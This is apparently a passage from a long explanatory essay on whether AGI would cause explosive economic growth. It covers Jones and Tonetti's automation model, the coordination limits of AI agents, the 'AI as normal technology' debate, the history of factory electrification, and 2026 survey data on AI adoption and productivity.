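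The estimates of σ come from ordinary changes in wages and prices, but the formula applies them to an input that becomes infinite. More data of the same kind would not fix this. The value of σ is also probably higher in the long run than in the short run. A hospital that suddenly had unlimited free diagnosis would need just as many nurses next year, but over twenty years it could reorganize treatment around early detection and perhaps need fewer.

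### The forecasts of 2024

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu used a simpler calculation to forecast a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years. He estimated that AI would profitably take over about 4.6% of the economy's tasks in that time and cut their cost by about 14%, and he multiplied the two figures.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over the decade.

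Neither forecast covered a machine that could take over most cognitive work, so both are poor evidence about AGI. Most estimates since then have been scenarios, like those of Korinek and his colleagues for 2030.

### Where past growth came from

Jones and Tonetti start from history instead. In their model, the economy needs a fixed set of tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. A firm switches a task to machines once they can do it more cheaply. At that moment the two methods cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep getting better at the task much faster than people would have. In their equation,

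productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's).

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks, plus everything unrelated to automation. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti put the baseline at −0.1% a year, capital's share at 35% and the machines' lead at 3.6 percentage points. Multiplying the lead by capital's share gives a contribution from machines of about 1.3 points a year, and adding the baseline brings total growth to about 1.2%.

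The baseline could plausibly be near zero even though workers today are far more productive than in 1950, because the official data already take out the effect of more schooling and the baseline leaves out help from machines. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today would probably not be much better than a graduate in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

To get these numbers, they had to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks, which no statistical office records. They used OpenAI's Deep Research tool in ChatGPT to list 100 to 150 tasks that each industry had needed throughout the period, and then to estimate how far each task had been automated in each decade. For private business as a whole, the average level of automation rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means that firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

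They call this their "heroic measurement", a fair description given that they had not yet repeated the exercise to see how much the answers vary. The published instructions to the model for car manufacturing also refer to the "fraction of farms" that had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the version for agriculture.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950, with machines still improving at the tasks they already did but taking on no new ones. They find that 87% of the productivity growth from then to 2023 would not have happened. Productivity would have risen by only about 12% instead of more than doubling, because the improving machines would have been confined to a part of the economy that mattered less and less.

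In agriculture, the loss would have been only 28%. For four other industries, they stop automation in 1987 and find losses of 20% in computers, 50% in both retail and software, and 57% in motor vehicles. They attribute the high figure for private business mainly to its earlier stopping date, which leaves more time for losses to build up.

The 87% is much less certain than it looks because it depends on σ and, even more, on ChatGPT's estimates of the rate of automation. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would otherwise have fallen. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' lead shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and nearly all of the growth came from something else. Machines have to spread to new tasks whatever these numbers are, but the claim that this spread accounts for most of past growth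 depends on them.

This history can support either side of the argument about AGI. It suggests that making machines much better at a few tasks does little for growth, which is a reason not to judge AI's effect on growth by how many tokens or theorems it produces. But if growth comes from handing over new tasks to machines, a machine that could learn any task would provide what growth depends on.

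### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add the feedback loop between automation and research to their model. They run the simulation at two speeds:

- **AI continues the past.** Machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people, as they have across private business. Growth creeps up from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed the same.
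- **AI breaks with the past.** All machines improve the way computers have, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2% a year, a rate the economy did not reach, so it is better to read its dates as intervals from the starting point. If all machines began today to improve the way computers do, the explosion would come about 40 years from now.

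At each speed, three outcomes are possible. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes and all income goes to the owners of capital. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth ends up at 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Workers then receive nearly all the income, because unlimited machines are worth almost nothing without the few people who can complete the work. This is the reverse of Restrepo's result. In the intermediate case, the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

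At the slower speed, nobody could tell these three endings apart from growth figures for the next 75 years. The intermediate case also shows how different the short and the long run can be. Its long-run growth rate is

Φ × n ÷ (1 − Φ),

where n is population growth and Φ is the strength of the loop from automation to new ideas and back. With n at 1% and Φ at 0.95, growth eventually reaches 19% a year, but only after a very slow approach. If Φ were 0.9, it would be 9%. At 1 or above, growth explodes, and a rougher formula in the same paper puts Φ at about 1. So even a future that continues the past could end with growth of a different order, and the model is not precise enough to say whether it would.

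Jones and Tonetti mark the paper as preliminary, and their figures have changed. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk they gave in February, reports that they then attributed about half of past growth to automation and expected explosive growth after a 75-year delay. The figures above are from the March 29 version. In Jones's slides from May, the fast simulation reaches 13% growth by 2040, up from just under 10%, while the slow one has hardly changed. A later version apparently lowers σ to 0.2, the value Bayesian Investor quoted in July. Based on the March paper's checks, that would lower the 87% figure to somewhere between 57% and 87%.

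Weak links also affect pay, because whatever is scarce earns more. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones explains that reading scans is only part of the job, so automating it makes the rest more valuable. He suggests that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise wages, whereas automating all of the tasks, as self-driving cars may do with Uber drivers' work, lowers wages.

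AI can do harm before it can do every task that growth depends on. A hospital needs power, drugs, staff and working computers to treat patients, but an attacker can stop it by disabling any one of these. Jones therefore argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI and may bring its dangers forward, for example if somebody uses an AI that excels at programming to hack the financial system.

### Would the last tasks be slow?

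The strongest objections concern the tasks that machines have not yet taken over. Jones and Tonetti infer how hard these will be to automate from the pattern since 1950, in which machines had to be designed for one task after another. They suggest that for decades people may continue to comfort patients with dementia at night, rewire renovated buildings, run kindergarten classes, negotiate delicate deals and play professional sport. Jones also points out that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since driverless vehicles raced across a desert in 2005.

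Bayesian Investor replies that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned on one task to others. The data that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by about 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human. A shortage of electricians would then no longer limit growth, though energy still might.

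Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticizes an earlier draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper for assuming that new ideas improve machines at all tasks together. If a shortage of electricians held back the whole economy, inventors would have a large financial incentive to build a machine that could do wiring. Coey also notes that the model does not account for AI improving AI in particular, and that it uses past data to set how easily researchers find new ideas, which AI may change.

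Coey's most direct proposal is to add digital workers to the model as a third way of doing any task, alongside people and ordinary machines. Their number would depend on investment in AI rather than on births, so they could relieve the shortage of human labour. Coey admits that it is "vastly easier to suggest extensions than to actually build models", and does not estimate how much any of these changes would speed up growth.

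The point about inventors is weaker than it seems. High wages have always rewarded anyone who could automate expensive work, so the historical rate already includes inventors' efforts. Digital workers are a better objection, but they only help with the tasks they can do. If they cannot comfort a patient or rewire a house, those tasks would still limit growth even with a billion digital workers.

The dispute is therefore mainly about how soon machines can do the remaining essential tasks. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. At the historical rate of automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, that share would take about 170 years to fall to 1%. Reaching 1% by 2030 would have required firms to automate about a third of the remaining tasks every year, 20 times the historical rate. Bayesian Investor's main evidence for such a jump is that AI can complete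 longer and longer tasks on a computer. The forecast depends most on whether AI will make similar progress in physical work, which is still an open question.

Full automation alone would not produce 30% growth. Bayesian Investor says that these assumptions should produce the higher forecast in Jones's own model, and a rough calculation with the March figures partly supports this. If machines did everything from 2030 and kept improving at the fast simulation's pace, growth would be about 26% a year in 2040. At the slow simulation's pace, it would be about 11%. Reaching 30% would require machines to improve even faster, perhaps because AI was doing the research.

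People could also keep doing what Restrepo calls supplementary work without holding back growth. Bayesian Investor doubts that care for dementia patients would limit an expanding industry. Jones and Tonetti assume in their model that every task is essential. That seems right for wiring, since factories and data centers need electricians, but much less so for professional sport. A list of tasks that machines cannot do is therefore of little use for predicting growth unless we also know which of them everything else depends on.

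### Limits that are not tasks

Some limits would remain even if machines could do everything that people do. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists five factors that hold back what extra intelligence can achieve:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells divide and animals grow at their own pace.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
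- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a vastly superior mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and fears can stop a technology that works, as happened to a large extent with nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

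Amodei applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. A laboratory waiting for mice to age gains little from a tenth genius, just as a farmer with one field gains little from a tenth tractor. It is therefore useful to ask how much additional intelligence would help with a particular problem, given everything else the problem requires.

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first and to weaken as AI systems find ways around them. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from animals, or design a better instrument when they lack data. AI could also help speed up clinical trials. He considers only the physical laws absolute. In terms of the formula, his view is that σ is low in the short run and rises with time, so he can accept most of the economists' argument and still expect a century of medical progress in a decade.

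Whether that is enough depends on how soon each workaround becomes available. A better experiment can replace a slow one within a year or two, but researchers still have to show that a drug meant to prevent dementia at 80 does so. Amodei's factors also explain why robots would not settle the argument about weak links. A robot could replace the nurse who runs a trial, but the patients would still have to be followed for years.

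### Agents that have to work together

Another limit is how well AI agents can work together in organizations. Firms do most economic work, and their members must divide up that work and fit the pieces together. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay from Google DeepMind, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that transforming the economy depends more on AI agents becoming good enough at this coordination than on their becoming good enough at separate skills. In a summary of the essay, Imas calls the single agent "the wrong economic object" and notes that most benchmarks do not yet track coordination.

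Their reasoning begins with differences between people. 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay and its technical paper, describes a test of 100 people in six fields, including mathematics, science and culture. People's scores in one field barely predicted their scores in another. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. Because copies of one model have the same weaknesses, a team of human specialists can beat a team of copies even if each copy is better than the average person.

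The technical paper *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models coordination with a measure of how a firm's productivity changes as its workforce grows. When this measure is below 1, a team gains from its first few members, but after that the confusion from adding more outweighs the benefit of their work. In one example, the best size for a firm made up only of AI agents is about seven agents. When the measure is above 1, every new member makes the others more productive, and nothing in the model stops the firm from growing until it takes over the market.

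Today's agents are well short of that. 新智元 reports that a team's output grows only as the number of AI agents raised to a power of 0.48 to 0.68, so ten agents produce three to five times as much as one. In tests of common workflows, teams of agents failed 41–87% of the time, often because they lost information when handing over work. On planning tasks where each step depends on the last, adding agents cut performance by 39–70%. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that large numbers of agents working on mathematics were hard to coordinate, and gave their cooperation less than 10% of the credit.

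This account allows for much more sudden change than Jones and Tonetti's, in which machines take over a few more tasks each year. If agents slowly become more skilled but coordinate no better, they gradually replace the specialists in mixed teams. If they are already skilled and their coordination passes the threshold, firms without people outcompete the others, and all the specialists are replaced at once. Growth could therefore change within a few years, even after a long ordinary period.

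The threshold is a feature of the model, though, and nobody has shown that real firms have one. There may also be a way around it if one better agent can do what used to take a team, as OpenAI's October results suggest, because there are then fewer handovers to get wrong. This works better for writing a proof than for running an airline, which involves doing thousands of different things at the same time.

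Some reports from companies fit the argument. Executives told Mollick (2026, *The Organizational AI Gap*) that a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive within a year, but that their companies as a whole had not boomed. In these cases, the agents work well enough with one person, and the weak link is everything that connects that person to the rest of the firm.

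Imas and his colleagues also expect AI to affect wages before employment. They illustrate this with an invented economy of six programmers, six writers and two coordinators, who program and write poorly but help the others work together. When AI of average human ability arrives, all 14 keep their jobs, but the specialists' pay falls by 30% and the coordinators' by 46%, because firms can now rent more of the same ability for the price of compute. If AI then surpasses the specialists without learning to coordinate, the specialists' pay falls by more than 90% from its peak, and the coordinators end up earning more than the specialists. The percentages depend on the numbers chosen for the example, but payroll data could test whether wages change before employment does. Steady employment alone would not show that AI had no effect, because pay could already be falling in the jobs that agents can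 do.

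## Will AGI spread through the economy faster than earlier technologies did?

Even a machine that could do most cognitive work would change the economy only as fast as firms, public bodies and households adopted it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect this to take decades. They gave their reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025 that has become the best-known case against treating AGI as a break with the past.

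### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species that will settle society's future by itself. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology". Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, points out that normal technologies can cause great upheaval, such as the bubbles and monopolies that came with railways and the farm jobs lost to the combustion engine. Some readers still find the word misleading. A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, objects that Narayanan himself expects AI to take over large parts of human occupations.

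*AI as Normal Technology* bases its forecast on a distinction between methods, products and adoption. Narayanan's slides of the same title, for a World Bank conference, divide adoption into early use by individuals and later adaptation by organizations and society.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
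| Building products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | A capable model is often not a reliable product |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic statistics | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

In an example from Jotwell, an online law journal, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is a product, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. A model that passes the bar exam has only shown what the method can do, since, as Narayanan says, lawyers do not spend all day answering bar exam questions.

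Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models are harder to check in advance. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health-records company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

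Safety also limits how fast AI can learn from practice. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could expand their tests on real roads only gradually.

Organizations are slow to adopt technology for other reasons. Changing a procedure, unlike changing a personal habit, takes agreement among many people and sometimes a new law. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the obvious drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier software has already sped up much of the work AI is good at, so AI often improves steps that were not bottlenecks.

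For these reasons, they hold that AGI is not a milestone. The atomic bomb was one, because nobody could miss the explosion and the bomb affected the war at once. They expect no level of AI ability to stand out in this way, and no immediate effect on the economy when a company reaches AGI, since firms would still need products, training and new procedures. They also argue that OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world more than a machine. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it experiment on patients.

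None of this requires AI progress to slow down, so Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor an impressive one is evidence for or against their view. They accept that recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which is a step in that direction but far from a runaway process.

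### The position in November 2026

In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in an announcement of a new research organization called STABL. They call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will.

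Kapoor and colleagues disagree with the many heads of AI companies who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and also with people who treat today's professions and regulations as fixed. In medicine, the company heads promise rapid cures for nearly every disease, and their opponents answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether trials could be faster, for example if computer simulations replaced some of the testing.

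This makes the forecast more conditional. If institutions are the main obstacle and can be reformed, AGI could spread faster than electricity did. A country that rewrote its rules for drug trials could have new medicines years before its neighbours. Kapoor and colleagues also plan regular tests for signs of recursive self-improvement, which the 2025 essay discussed only briefly.

### How long factories took to gain from electricity

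Most of the historical case for slow diffusion comes from electric motors. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used them to explain why computers had done so little for productivity, and Buteau applies the same reasoning to AI in *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's account of David's research.

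Factories were slow to benefit from electricity mainly because of their layout. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to it. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved some energy but didn't change how the work was organized.

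The larger gains came from giving each machine its own electric motor. Factory owners could then arrange machines in the order the work required, on one floor of a lighter building, and switch off the ones they were not using. Devine (1983) traces this change from 1880 to 1930 in *From Shafts to Wires* and concludes that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same capital and labour.

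Taking full advantage of electric motors often meant building a new factory, and owners did not want to scrap one that still worked. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, owners made the change once mains electricity was cheaper and more reliable and limits on immigration had pushed up wages. David found that electric motors supplied only slightly more than half of factories' mechanical power in the early 1920s, when the productivity gains finally appeared. Productivity in US manufacturing then grew by more than 5% a year for the rest of the decade.

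The delay had other causes besides reorganization. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) compares individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that adopted electricity became much more productive, yet many manufacturers did without it, partly because they lacked finance or infrastructure. This weakens the analogy with AI, since a firm with an internet connection and a credit card can start using a language model the same day. If a shortage of loans and power lines caused much of electricity's delay, AI will need less time than electricity's history suggests.

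### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), explain why a new technology can at first seem to leave productivity unchanged or even lower it. A firm that adopts it also has to retrain staff and redesign procedures. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work but miss most of what it produces, because the firm does not sell it. Measured productivity therefore dips, then rises faster than actual productivity, in the shape of a J.

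Suppose 100 employees each produce one unit a day. The firm takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the work around AI, so daily output falls to 90 units and measured productivity drops by 10%. If all 100 can then produce 1.15 units each, measured productivity rises 28% from its low point, although the lasting improvement is 15%. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that US productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure after counting the unmeasured investment that went with computers and software.

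Optimists can use the theory to explain flat productivity, but a useless technology would also leave productivity flat. If a firm is in the dip, however, it should be spending heavily on reorganization, and its measured productivity should have fallen. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. Most of these firms therefore seem closer to the start of reorganization than to the middle.

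A later rise in productivity growth might also be temporary. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, point out that the light bulb raised growth only while it was spreading. Once everyone had electric light, output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than before. To keep growth high, a technology has to keep leading to new inventions, as the dynamo did, or improve research itself, as the microscope did. For the first decade or two, productivity figures might not show which kind of technology AI is.

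### Does slow adoption make AI normal?

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, writer Olivia Helen accepts that institutions absorb technology slowly, and thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognizable by 2035. But Helen argues that slow adoption is evidence about the institutions rather than the technology. Earlier technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, whereas AI does some of the thinking, so electricity may be the wrong comparison. Helen also objects to expecting continuity because earlier predictions of upheaval failed, since that reasoning would rule out any change larger than those of the past.

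Chess shows how a long period of partnership between people and computers can hide a change of this kind. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which a person and a computer play as a team. According to Helen, the human partner stopped contributing anything in about 2013, but Kasparov argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computer alone.

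Helen's logic is sound, since farming took thousands of years to spread and still transformed human life. But the argument is about whether AI differs in kind, so it gives no reason to expect AI to spread quickly. It is also of little use to a government that needs to know how many people will lose their jobs by 2035.

### Reasons to expect a faster spread

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes the fullest argument that AGI will spread quickly. The Californian research group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) summarizes it as one in which AI agents surpass people at virtually every task within two years. The group thinks Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to cautious organizations, because the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads.

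The AI Futures Project argues that AI fits easily into existing work because people can consult it as they would an assistant. A hospital that wanted a sepsis-prediction tool had to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its doctors. Today a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether anything is missing, without involving the hospital. The project cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

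Narayanan and Kapoor cite a different survey, by the American Medical Association, in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys' results probably differ because they used different questions and samples, so neither is a safe guide to what most doctors do. Unofficial use still differs from electrification, because no machinist could bring a private motor to work. But its benefits are limited. A doctor who checks a plan with a chatbot may make fewer mistakes, but sees the same patients in the same clinic, much as the early electric factories kept their shafts and belts.

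The AI Futures Project also expects adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter far more than adoption by anyone else. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI. If they automate their own research, they could reach superintelligence while most other firms are still setting their policies on AI use, and then use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, such as bureaucracy. The group concedes that factories would take longer because they may need robots and new equipment.

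If this argument is right, the share of ordinary businesses that use AI hardly matters. The argument depends on AI dramatically speeding up AI research, which the group expects to happen within two to ten years of its 2025 reply. If it doesn't, AI companies' rapid adoption of their own products is weak evidence of how soon a hospital or a builder will change.

Existing networks are another reason to expect AGI to spread quickly. In the 1990s, a household had to buy a computer and pay for a slow, expensive connection to use the internet, which had few websites. A new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that diffusion takes longer than deployment because people still have to learn what a product is good for. They think instant availability has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, although it feels much faster because people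 constantly have to decide whether to use the latest feature.

Their best example also shows how quickly a barrier to adoption can disappear. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. Then GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, and use rose dramatically, although people had not changed their habits or learned a new skill.

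The strongest reason to expect AGI to spread quickly is that, unlike earlier technologies, it could fit into an existing firm by learning a job as a new employee does. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings around electric motors because a motor could not learn how a factory worked. But firms constantly hire people without redesigning anything, and the new employees learn the software, the customers' habits and whom to ask for help. Once an AGI had learned a common accounting system, its developer could also copy that skill to every other firm that used the system.

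Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical of AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for workers. Their scepticism is reasonable for today's systems, and Hassabis still lists continuous learning among the abilities AGI will need. But an AI that could not learn on the job would hardly count as AGI, so the lack of that ability today is a weaker reason to expect AGI itself to spread slowly.

Other obstacles would remain. Laws often require a qualified person to sign an audit or prescribe a drug, and somebody has to be liable for mistakes. If a firm only filled its old positions with AI, it would get cheaper labour but none of the gains from reorganizing its work. AGI could therefore spread quickly while much of its effect on productivity came later. New firms designed around AI could avoid this delay, but they would have to win customers from the old ones.

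### How many people and firms use AI?

Estimates of business use vary widely because researchers count different things. The Census Bureau surveys a large sample of US businesses every two weeks. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports data from the payments company Ramp, which records whether its customers paid for an AI product. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of whom work for organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). For individual workers, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) uses a survey by the polling firm Gallup.

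| Measure | Latest figure in 2026 | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| US workplaces that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% | Census Bureau |
| US businesses that paid for AI during the month | 56% | Ramp |
| Firms that use AI, in four countries | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Organizations that regularly use AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% | McKinsey |
| Organizations that report any effect on operating profit | 37% | McKinsey |
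| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup |
| US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | Gallup |

The Census figure is the best guide to the typical US business, but it counts a corner shop and a large office equally. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) puts the share using AI at about 41% for businesses with at least 250 employees and a little over 20% for the smallest.

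Comparable Census figures go back only to November 2025, when the Bureau stopped asking about AI use "in producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function. From the first survey with the broader question to early October 2026, AI use rose from 17.3% to 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In October 2026 an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which may confuse some businesses.

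That is about eight percentage points a year. If that pace held, half of US workplaces would be using AI by the end of 2029 and nine in ten by late 2034, about twelve years after the release of ChatGPT. Firms have also been adopting AI faster than they expected. The latest figure is 2.3 percentage points above what they predicted six months earlier.

Twelve years would be much faster than the 35 that Jovanovic and Rousseau measured for electricity, but they used a more demanding measure of adoption. They measured electricity's share of the power that industries used, whereas the Census counts a business as an AI user if one employee used a chatbot once in two weeks.

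### Comparison with the personal computer and the internet

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed American adults in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, and found that about 40% were using generative AI. They found that the internet had reached about 20% after two years and the personal computer about 20% after three. At work, though, generative AI had spread only about as fast as the personal computer, so much of its lead came from use at home.

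Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer was expensive and a chatbot can be free, so more people would try the chatbot. They add that AI accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours in the 2024 survey. Measured by hours of use, AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer.

Helen replies that search engines, social media and smartphones are better comparisons, and all of them spread within years. The AI Futures Project adds that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That is fair for products that give a quick, valuable answer. But AGI would matter mainly because it could do people's work, and the share of work it did would then be an obvious measure of its importance.

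More than a billion people now use AI, about four years after ChatGPT's release. The internet reached its first billion users in about 2005, roughly a decade after it opened to the general public. AI's faster spread shows how much existing networks help, since most of its users already had a phone or computer and a connection. It does not show that these users have changed how they work. Neither does a popular chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that the next 100 million took about a year.

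### Productivity so far

The IMF (2025) calls AI's contribution to productivity modest so far but, judging by computing, expects it to come faster than that of earlier general-purpose technologies. McKinsey's profit figures show little sign of acceleration. In its survey of May and June 2026, 37% of organizations reported that AI had some effect on operating profit, compared with 39% in the previous survey. Profit is an imperfect test because competition can force firms to pass savings on to customers, but firms that cut costs before their competitors should still have noticed an effect on profit.

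Workers report larger effects than executives do. For *AI and Time at Work* (2026), Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. A third of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, and 9% of all workers said it saved them eight hours or more. Counting only those minimum amounts, the average saving across all workers is about an hour a week, or 2.4% of a 40-hour week. If workers used all the saved time to produce more, output per hour would rise by about 2.5%, more than a typical year's productivity growth.

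Workers may overestimate the time they save, or use it for longer breaks and improving the look of slides. The 9% account for more than half of all hours saved, while 55% of workers do not use AI regularly. Gallup's results suggest that the way people organize work has changed little. Frequent users reported spending less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in how much they collaborate.

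The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expect it to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. That would add substantially to the usual 2% annual growth in US income per person, but would still be far from explosive growth.

Figures for the whole economy are harder to interpret. In May 2026 Thompson described US growth as average and noted that unemployment was below 5%. Lichtenberg reports that US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion, or 2.1% of GDP, above its 2022 level. Building data centers increases output even if using them hasn't yet made anyone more productive, so a few years of faster growth could reflect construction more than AI's usefulness.

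### Which of these limits would apply to AGI?

Adoption figures from 2026 are for AI systems that need supervision and often fail at long jobs. Those weaknesses would not slow the adoption of AGI, but laws, habits and contracts probably would. The figures do not separate these causes, so they cannot show how fast AGI would spread.

Programming and driving suggest that the speed of adoption depends both on how well the AI works and on what stands in its way. AI has become good at writing code, programs are relatively easy to test, and programmers have adopted it rapidly, with use of coding agents inside OpenAI doubling about every month. Self-driving cars still meet resistance even though, according to Kapoor and colleagues, they are safer than human drivers. Better AI would not remove that resistance by itself.

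AGI would probably spread unevenly, reaching software companies well before hospitals and schools. A shortage of chips could also slow adoption, since even firms eager to automate half their office work would have to wait for enough data centers to run the models.

The most informative evidence would come from an occupation in which AI could do the whole job acceptably. If most employers then switched within two or three years, the history of electricity would be a poor guide to AGI. If they took fifteen years, Narayanan and Kapoor's case would be much stronger. Thompson quotes François Chollet as saying that AI still cannot do any job from 2022 "end-to-end". If Chollet is right, this test has not yet begun.

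## Are the claims speculation or promotion?

AI has not yet taken over a whole occupation, so people judge claims about AGI partly by who is making them. Critics say that the claims can't be tested, make money for the people who repeat them, and come from an ideology. Each criticism needs its own evidence, because whether a claim can be tested doesn't depend on whether the person making it profits.

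### Can anyone test the claims?

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus.** People use the same word for different goals.
- **Supercharging bad science.** Vague concepts lead to experiments that cannot fail.
- **Presuming value-neutrality.** Researchers treat political and ethical choices as technical ones.
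- **Goal lottery.** Money, fashion or luck decides which goals researchers adopt.
- **Generality debt.** Developers promise a system that can do anything and put off deciding what it is for.
- **Normalized exclusion.** Experts in other fields, and the people a system will affect, have no say in its goals.

The first two matter most for testing. If nobody says what AGI is, almost any result can count as a step towards it and none can count against it. The word "general" alone has at least eight meanings in the research that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reviewed. It can refer to how many tasks a system does, whether it can do unfamiliar tasks, or how many kinds of data it accepts. A new model could therefore be more general than an earlier one in one sense and less so in another.

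A definition of AGI can be precise without measuring general intelligence. In December 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant could verify that figure, but a company could also earn that much from advertising without building AGI.

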